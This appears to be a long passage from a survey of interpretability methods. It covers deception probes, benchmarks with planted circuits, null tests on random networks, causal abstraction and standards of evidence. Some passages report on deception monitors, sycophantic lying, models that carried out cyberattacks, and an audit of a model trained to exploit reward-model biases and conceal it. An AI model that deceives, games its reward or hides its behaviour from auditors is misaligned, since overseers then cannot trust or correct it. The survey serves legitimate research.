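In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find truth directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind of statement generally worked on the others, but failed on *sycophantic lying*, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. Its single direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test about concealing insider trading.

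In a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, steering along a general direction of this kind made right answers slightly less likely relative to wrong ones, multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by about 0.93 on average. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth multiplied the ratio by about 1.05. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. However, the effects are small, and the steering test used only factual questions, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. It might have done better in a test on sycophantic answers.

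A monitor still has to work on data unlike its training data. Bajwa and Poesio trained deception probes on pairs of identical statements, one after an instruction to be honest and one after an instruction to deceive. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on a new test built in much the same way, with identical replies that followed different instructions. On the role-playing scenarios, where the honest and deceptive replies differed, the best score was 0.706. The first score may have been high largely because the activations still carried information about the instructions.

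The layer where probes best detect a behaviour can be a poor place to change it. Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes situations worked best at layer 20, while steering affected the model's judgement most in layers 6 to 10. It would be sensible to put a monitor at layer 20 even if steering there had no effect.

How useful a monitor is depends on how rare the behaviour it detects is, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In 1,000 replies, it would raise about 11 alarms on average, of which only 0.9 would be correct.

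## Tests on systems whose workings are known

When a probe and an intervention give conflicting results on a language model, researchers have no known answer to check them against. Some have therefore tried the same methods on systems they already understand. They test whether a method finds a mechanism known to be present, and whether it falsely finds one in a system known to lack any relevant mechanism. Both tests are necessary because a method that flagged every neuron would pass the first, but it would also find a mechanism in a network with random weights.

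### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation.

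In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. By the usual logic of such experiments, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would be considered specific to that game, even though the processor's transistors perform general operations.

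This conclusion is wrong, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. Which games fail depends on which operations they need while starting up, and the pattern would probably not hold for other games. Ablation in a neural network can mislead in the same way when the experimenter compares only a few tasks. Dai and colleagues' erasure test on BERT is less prone to this error, because they compared the damage to one relation with the damage to all the others.

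Observing the transistors was misleading too. The activity of some varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting it. Other methods were partly right. One tested which regions' activity predicted activity elsewhere. It correctly found that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall.

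*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a similar experiment with larger parts. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and finds that the ones with no picture all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the picture depends on the card, which has one main job. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip could roughly separate functions this way, though they would not call that understanding.

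A chip differs from a brain or a trained network, which is an obvious objection to the test. Jonas and Kording agree that brains are noisier, more redundant and far more parallel, and that evolution works differently from a small team of engineers. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenter has complete access to it.

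The most important difference between the chip and a trained network is probably redundancy. Removing any one of about 44% of the chip's transistors breaks all three games, whereas a language model often has backups for the unit removed. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often ablation misleads in language models, but it is still a good reason not to name a unit after the task that its removal disrupts.

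### Transformers with a known circuit

A *circuit* is the set of units and connections that carries out a task. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the circuit in advance. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most weights and activations in these transformers are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. A method might find the circuit just by selecting the parts that are nonzero.

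Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from compiled programs, and the last was a simplified version of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2. The training had three main parts:

1. They assigned each step of the program to an attention head or MLP layer in the new network.
2. They ran the program and the network on two inputs and copied the result of one step from one run into the other. They penalised the network if its output then differed from the program's.
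3. They also swapped the activations of heads and layers with no assigned step, and penalised any change in the output.

Without the third part, the unassigned heads and layers affected the output. With it, swapping their activations had little effect, and the distribution of weights looked much like that of an ordinary network.

Zeroing the unassigned parts could still change the output. Gupta and colleagues say the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but the result also fits the common view that zeroing is unreliable. Training only requires that swapping an unassigned unit's activation not change the output, so the unit can still supply a constant that later layers need, as h3 does in the toy network. Even in a network built to have a known circuit, which units count as part of the circuit depends partly on the intervention.

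They then tested search methods on 16 of the networks, scoring each method by its AUROC for ranking connections in the circuit above those outside it. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which units it can mask without spoiling the output. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had mostly worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

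Plain attribution patching did poorly, probably because the networks, trained until every swap gave the right result, had very small gradients. A version with integrated gradients, which was designed for that kind of problem, did about as well as ACDC.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on one planted circuit and on ordinary language models. No one knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so they measured how well the circuit that a method found could reproduce the model's behaviour when the rest of the model received activations from a different input. If m is the difference between the scores of two answers, then

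faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where "empty" means that every component has been replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit found, the faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. They calculated this for circuits of many sizes and averaged the distance from 1, so a lower distance is better.

The table gives the AUROC for the planted circuit and the distance for two ordinary models on the name-completion task.

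| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
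| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average across the tasks, but not on the planted circuit. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors instead of intervening, did about as well on the planted circuit but barely beat random scores in Qwen. Small differences in the first column mean little, because there is only one planted network and even random scores differed from the expected 0.5 by 0.06.

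The strangest result is the 0.28 for exact patching, the method that attribution patching approximates. Mueller and colleagues note that exact patching tests each connection separately and that they ran it on fewer examples because it was slow. But too few examples should push the score towards 0.5, so something systematic must have placed the planted connections low in the ranking. Perhaps some of them had negative effects and the ranking took account of the sign.

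The benchmark also tests methods for locating a single variable. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might represent whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing that representation with its counterpart from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which trains its direction on such swaps, usually did best. When the variable was a city's continent in Gemma-2 2B, its swaps produced the predicted output 75% of the time, averaged across layers. The figure was 66% for selected single coordinates of the activation vector, 64% for selected sparse autoencoder features, and 48% for the whole vector. Sparse autoencoders therefore had no advantage over single coordinates, which they were meant to improve on.

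Every method scored at chance on the carry-the-one variable in Gemma-2, and the best score at any layer of Llama-3.1 8B was 65%. Mueller and colleagues accept that these models may contain no such variable, so a low score on this part of the benchmark may reflect a wrong guess about the model rather than a bad method. High scores are also less conclusive for distributed alignment search than for the other methods, because Makelov and colleagues used it to find an effective direction even in an MLP layer with random weights.

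### Facts written into chosen weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted facts in pretrained language models. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each sentence, they chose a random set of neurons in the MLP layers and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then measured what share of those neurons each localization method recovered.

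A second test used text that models had memorised during ordinary training. It switched off the neurons that each method selected and checked whether the model forgot the target text but still remembered other memorised texts.

The two tests ranked five methods in the same order, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the tests had nothing in common. The methods included Dai and colleagues' attribution score and a brute-force search that zeroed neurons. The best was Hard Concrete, a learned mask adapted from research on shrinking networks. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. However, no method could cleanly erase a single text, because the selected neurons also mattered to other texts.

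The planted answer is also incomplete. Only the chosen weights changed, so they must contain what was new, but the model still needs its other weights to recognise the prompt and produce English. If a method selects a neuron whose weights did not change, the first test counts this as a mistake, even though the model may use that neuron to recall the sentence.

The unlearning experiment by Boglioni and colleagues, described in the section on causal tracing, is a newer version of this design. They planted the details by continuing the models' ordinary training rather than making each model memorise one sentence.

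### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared related to the task. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and a threshold of 5%, for example, about 500 would pass by chance.

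Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, they found many. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

A standard correction should remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because it need not be due to chance. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that "excellent" tends to appear in positive reviews. The probe is then using information that is present in the activations, even though the network did not learn to put it there.

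Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on chance, for example on the sample or the random seed. The uncorrected correlations are a case of this.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT had this problem.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
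- *Mismatch*: the measurement does not match the claim, as when someone reports that a probe can read a property and concludes that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error. To deal with much of the mismatch, they recommend comparing the result with *null models*, such as copies of the network with random weights, in the same spirit as the random weights used to test saliency maps and the random labels used to test probes. If B is the number of null models, then

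p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

### One probe, three comparisons

In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explained. R² was already about 0.45 at the embeddings, before the first layer. They then made 100 copies of the model that kept the embeddings but had random weights in every layer. In the last layer of these copies, R² averaged about 0.38.

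Suppose the trained model scored 0.48 in its last layer, and none of the 100 copies did as well. Then p = 1/101, or about 0.01. The size of the effect depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Their score | Gain in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the average location every time | 0 | 0.48 |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| The embeddings alone | 0.45 | 0.03 |

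The first comparison overstates what the layers add because it includes information that the embeddings already contained. The second also overstates it, because random layers damage that information. A layer that passed the embeddings on unchanged would add nothing, yet it would score 0.45, well above the random copies.

In the actual experiment, the trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings. The comparison with random layers is not enough to establish this, and the comparison with the embeddings is more relevant. The embeddings are also trained, so even the 0.45 partly reflects what the model learnt.

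They applied the same test to BERT, this time randomising the whole model. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The trained model's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, and with only 1,000 sentences the test might have missed a modest difference. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

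Some probes pass this comparison. The best probe for the Othello board was far more accurate on the trained network than on the random one. This is probably because the board's state depends on a long sequence of moves, whereas the sentiment of a review is often obvious from a few words.

### Plausible features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing results from a network that has learnt nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples had activated the feature.

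In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones. A further control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. So the descriptions depend on tokens having consistent vectors, but not necessarily on anything the layers have learnt.

Features from random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. "Responds to the word 'Tuesday'" can be an accurate description of a feature in a random network, and a test of accuracy will rightly give it a high score. Finding out what training added also requires measuring how abstract the features are.

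Sparse autoencoders have done better on the null test in other settings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores differed between trained and random single-layer transformers, and they found a clearer gap in their own smallest models. Autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many concepts correspond to rare words, so a random network can preserve them. A chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to a single move.

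*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model, and found that these partly random autoencoders could match fully trained ones on several benchmarks, including tests of interpretability and causal editing. It also found that, on artificial data with known features, autoencoders could reconstruct the activations well without recovering those features.

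### How far the results carry over

Attribution patching with integrated gradients has performed best at recovering known circuits, and learned masks have performed best at finding planted sentences. Neither result shows how often these methods would report a circuit or a memory in a network that has none. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which searches for circuits and for high-level variables both produced explanations of random networks. Probes have passed the null test for the Othello board but failed it for sentiment in BERT, so a pass supports only the particular finding, not probing in general.

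Gupta and colleagues warn that their networks are very small and perform one task each, while a language model performs many at once. But they regard the networks as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on large models. The benchmark scores are some evidence against this. Plain attribution patching did badly on their networks, apparently because of the unusually small gradients, yet its distance on GPT-2 Small was 0.03, almost as good as exact patching. Information flow routes, by contrast, scored well on a planted circuit and poorly in Qwen.

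The matching rankings that Chang and colleagues found are better evidence that planted tests can predict performance on real memories. Their design is also less artificial, because most of the network is an ordinary language model with its other knowledge in place. Its main weakness is that the researchers chose at random which weights would store the planted fact. Ordinary training may spread a fact over many more weights, or put it in weights that the model also uses for other facts, and either would make the fact harder to find.

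## What counts as good evidence

Unless researchers planted a fact in a language model themselves, they don't know in advance where it is stored, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim about its location. Philosophers, interpretability researchers and AI companies' safety teams have proposed quite different standards, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

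### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for representation in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- The activations carry information about the feature.
- The activations influence the model's behaviour in a way that matters to the task.
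- The model is capable of misrepresenting the feature.

The first two conditions are close to "encoded" and "used". Harding's own wording of the second, quoted in *Representation in large language models* (2025), is stricter than the summary because it requires the system to use the information itself. For example, the toy unit h4 influences the output but doesn't meet Harding's condition, because the network uses only the unit's sign and not the information about x.

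Suppose a model has to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" or "are". To test the first condition, a researcher could train a probe for the number of the subject and compare it with a probe trained on random labels. To test the second, the researcher could replace the singular value in the activations with the plural one and check whether the model switches from "is" to "are". To test the third, the researcher could look at sentences where the model wrongly writes "are". If the probe's output is "plural" in those sentences and "singular" where the model is right, the activations misrepresent the subject, which would explain the mistake. Researchers can also cause a misrepresentation on purpose, as they did by editing the board representation in Othello-GPT.

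Harding needs the third condition because an account based on information alone may not allow for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. On that view, a broken thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a 10-degree room does not carry the information that the room is at 20 degrees, even though it misrepresents the temperature.

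*Representation in large language models* raises two objections to Harding's conditions. The first is that they are relative to a task, so the same activations might represent number when the model chooses a verb but not when it does something else. This makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The second is that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain success and failure, so the third condition is unnecessary.

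The first objection matters less for locating knowledge than for a general theory of representation, because every intervention tests particular prompts and so supports only a task-specific claim. The second objection may be right about the definition, but misrepresentation is still worth keeping as a test. A match between the probe's misreadings and the model's mistakes is much less likely to occur by chance than high average accuracy.

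### Causes and side effects

Millière and Buckner argue that ordinary probing provides evidence only about the first condition. They compare it to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to do this, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

They base their alternative on *interventionism*, a theory of causation from the philosophy of science. On this theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed. By this definition, the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small are direct causes of the answer. Removing them had little effect because other heads compensated, but removing them while holding the other heads fixed has a large effect.

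The definition is too broad. The toy unit h3 and the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are both direct causes of the output, although neither carries much information about the input. In a large network, setting almost any connected unit to an extreme enough value will change the output a little.

Millière and Buckner therefore ask that an intervention change behaviour in the way the hypothesis predicts. They also ask that the change not be explainable by the intervention having pushed the network into a state unlike anything in training. Swapping in an activation from a matched input partly meets both demands, while zeroing the activation often meets neither.

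### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Claims about circuits need further standards because they concern a set of units rather than one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out three in their study of how GPT-2 Small predicts a name. Let F be a measure of performance, M the whole model, and C the circuit with everything outside it ablated.

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs like the model, so F(C) ≈ F(M).
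- *Completeness*: the two still match after the same damage. For every set K of units in the circuit, F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K).
- *Minimality*: every unit v in the circuit matters in some situation. There is some set K such that removing v as well as K makes a substantial difference to F.

Suppose the output is max(h1, h2), both units are normally 1, and a third unit, h5, has no effect.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
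|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Yes | No: without h1, the circuit gives 0 and the model 1 | Yes |
| h1 and h2 | Yes | Yes | Yes: h2 matters once h1 is gone |
| h1, h2 and h5 | Yes | Yes | No: h5 never matters |

Faithfulness alone would accept all three circuits. Completeness is what forces a researcher to include the backup.

The 26-head circuit for names recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, so it was fairly faithful. Completeness is much harder to establish. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. They found a good match on random samples, but a search for failures turned up subsets where the circuit and the model differed a great deal, so they accepted that the circuit was incomplete.

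All three standards also depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Even the circuits that Gupta and colleagues planted could pass or fail depending on the value used to replace the ablated activations.

### Testing an algorithm with swaps

A faithful circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behavior, but not what each part computes. *Causal abstraction* tests a hypothesis about those computations. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, assigns each variable to a place in the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. An *interchange intervention* does this by patching activations and comparing the result with the algorithm's prediction.

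Take a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1, a function called XOR:

s = A + B

w = 1 if A and B are both 1, otherwise 0

output = 1 if s − 2w is above 0, otherwise 0

A researcher might propose that it follows this algorithm:

P = at least one input is 1

Q = the inputs are not both 1

output = P and Q

The proposed mapping has s hold P (any value above 0 means true) and w hold Q (0 means true). To test it, the researcher runs both the algorithm and the network on a base input, but gives one variable the value it has on a source input.

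| Base (A, B) | Source (A, B) | Swapped | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | P, held in s | 1 | 1, from s = 1 and w = 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Q, held in w | 1 | 1, from s = 2 and w = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Q, held in w | 0 | 0, from s = 1 and w = 1 |

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. Here it is 100% over all possible swaps. If the researcher had assigned P to w instead, the first row would have revealed the mistake. The algorithm would still predict 1, but the network's output would stay at 0 because w is 0 on both inputs.

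In the last row, the network is in a state that no real input produces, since w is 1 only when s is 2. Interchange interventions disrupt the network less than zeroing does, but they can still create combinations that never occurred in training.

### Why the mapping needs limits

In the XOR example, each variable corresponds to one neuron. A more general version transforms the activations, swaps part of the result, and then reverses the transformation. Distributed alignment search, for instance, uses a rotation, so a variable can lie along any direction. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the transformation to be linear.

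Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network under fairly weak assumptions. One of the assumptions is that the network gives different inputs different activations. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name-completion task, even though those models could not do the task.

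This is possible because the mapping can do the computation itself. If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input, compute P and Q, and store them wherever the researcher wants to swap them. When it maps back to activations, it can choose ones from which the remaining layers produce the required answer. Pimentel and colleagues had found the same weakness in unlimited probes.

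Requiring a linear mapping restores much of the content, because a linear mapping cannot perform most computations in the network's place. But linearity alone is not enough. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even in a layer with random weights. A careful study would also test the mapping on inputs not used to train it and run the same search on a randomised copy of the network.

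The remaining objection is that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Success is meaningless if the mapping can be too complex, but a strict limit can hide a real mechanism. For example, the linear probe for black and white discs in Othello-GPT failed only because of how researchers had labelled the discs. A failed search under a strict limit is therefore weak evidence that the variable is absent.

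### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

More than one explanation may satisfy even strict limits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates whose values were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or roughly 45,500 in all.

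They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms, the one above ("at least one, and not both") and "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 mappings with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. By this standard, the network implements both algorithms in several places.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The search for circuits required only perfect accuracy, so a circuit with a useless connection added could count as another circuit. Requiring minimality would remove such circuits, and requiring completeness would remove some that leave out a working alternative. But the 159 mappings had already passed a test that excluded redundant versions, and Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest explanation still did not narrow the choice to one.

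As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. A language model is enormously larger than these networks but is also trained to do far more, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

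They also checked one larger network, which had two layers of 128 neurons and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which were small enough to search, they found 3,209 valid circuits. This suggests that the ambiguity extends beyond toy tasks, though the part they searched was still tiny.

Méloux and colleagues are open to the idea that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This idea is reasonable for someone who wants to predict what a network will do, but less helpful for someone who wants to delete a phone number from a model, because two explanations that locate the number in different places would lead them to change different weights.

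For those who want a unique explanation, they suggest moving closer to the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They also mention judging an explanation by many different kinds of test. Both approaches would rule out some explanations, but neither guarantees that only one will remain.

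### Claims that an experiment could refute

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos called for a more basic standard, that claims be falsifiable. They thought too much of the field built intuitions instead of testing hypotheses. A heatmap or a picture of what activates a neuron can give researchers ideas, but it often makes no prediction that could fail. For example, the claim "this neuron is involved in recognising dogs" is compatible with nearly any result. A testable version would be "removing this neuron will lower accuracy on dogs by more than removing any of 100 random neurons."

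Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, extend this into three requirements. Claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, so that engineers can rely on them when repairing a fault; reproducible, so that engineers can tell a real fault from noise; and predictive, so that engineers can anticipate failures.

They think the evidence for many current causal claims is too weak. Changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as changing a different feature. They cite a "refusal" feature that researchers identified in conversations but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

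Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that triggers the masculine form might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it may not be. No experiment on similar data can distinguish these two cases, so the researcher needs sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not.

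These demands would improve almost any study, but a claim can meet them all and still be wrong about location. In the toy network, the claim "h2 predicts the output" is falsifiable, reproducible and perfectly predictive, yet the network never uses h2. Reproducibility requires repeated tests of one network to agree on a location, but there is no reason to expect that location to be the same in every trained network. The attention link that matched brackets, for example, was in a different layer in a model trained from different random weights.

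### Explanations that help someone

Some of the largest interpretability teams now judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the Google DeepMind team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now works directly on problems that matter for safe AI development and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems.

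Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Another is that models have misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what drove the models' decisions.

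*Natural language autoencoders* are a good example of a tool built for this purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector h in place of a token and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the error

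‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

so the text has to contain whatever the reconstructor needs. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model.

The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's texts described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

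They also tested the texts by intervention. When the model was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the verbaliser's text to be about a mouse, ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often ended with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time. The edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided that problem by using a prompt that rewarded even numbers. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text about that prompt, and the model produced more odd numbers.

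In a larger test, AI agents had to work out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known biases in a reward model (the system that grades answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

By the pragmatic standard these are real successes, and finding the faulty examples did not require knowing where the model stored its guess about the user. But a method can be useful without showing where information is stored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which part of an activation produced a given text, and that the verbaliser might infer things the activation does not encode. It does invent details, and when given a passage on Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage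 did not contain. Its claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred over neighbouring tokens.

This problem is more acute in the audit because the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the reward-model biases. When it mentioned them, the knowledge could have come from the activation, the verbaliser's weights or both. An auditor can use the answer whatever its source, but testing whether the information was present at that layer would require a control, such as giving the same verbaliser activations from a model without the hidden training.

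Location also affected how well the tool worked. Verbalisers trained just before the middle of the audited model mentioned reward-model biases, while those trained two-thirds of the way through did not. In the couplet experiment, replacing the whole activation had no effect in Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning. So even a researcher who cares only about results has some reason to locate the information.

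### What each claim needs

Much of the disagreement over standards comes from people using "located" for claims that need different evidence. It is easy to confuse the claim that a network uses a unit with the claim that the unit is necessary or sufficient. A network that outputs max(h1, h2) uses both units, although either is sufficient for a high output and neither is necessary. A network that outputs min(h1, h2) also uses both, but each is necessary for a high output and neither is sufficient.

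The table gives the least evidence that would justify each claim, for the inputs tested.

| Claim about a place in the network | Minimum evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It encodes the information | A probe of a stated kind recovers it on new inputs | The same probe on random labels, on a copy with random weights and on the input embeddings |
| The network uses the information there | Swapping in the value from a matched input changes the output as predicted, on inputs not used to find the place | Equally large swaps along random directions, and a check for dormant pathways |
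| It is necessary | The output suffers when a realistic but uninformative value replaces the activation | Removing the same number of comparable units, and a measure specific to the knowledge in question |
| It is sufficient | Restoring it in a corrupted run recovers the answer | Restoring comparable units, and a second kind of corruption |
| The knowledge is editable there | Changing the weights changes the fact in new phrasings and leaves related facts alone | The same edit at other layers and at random places |
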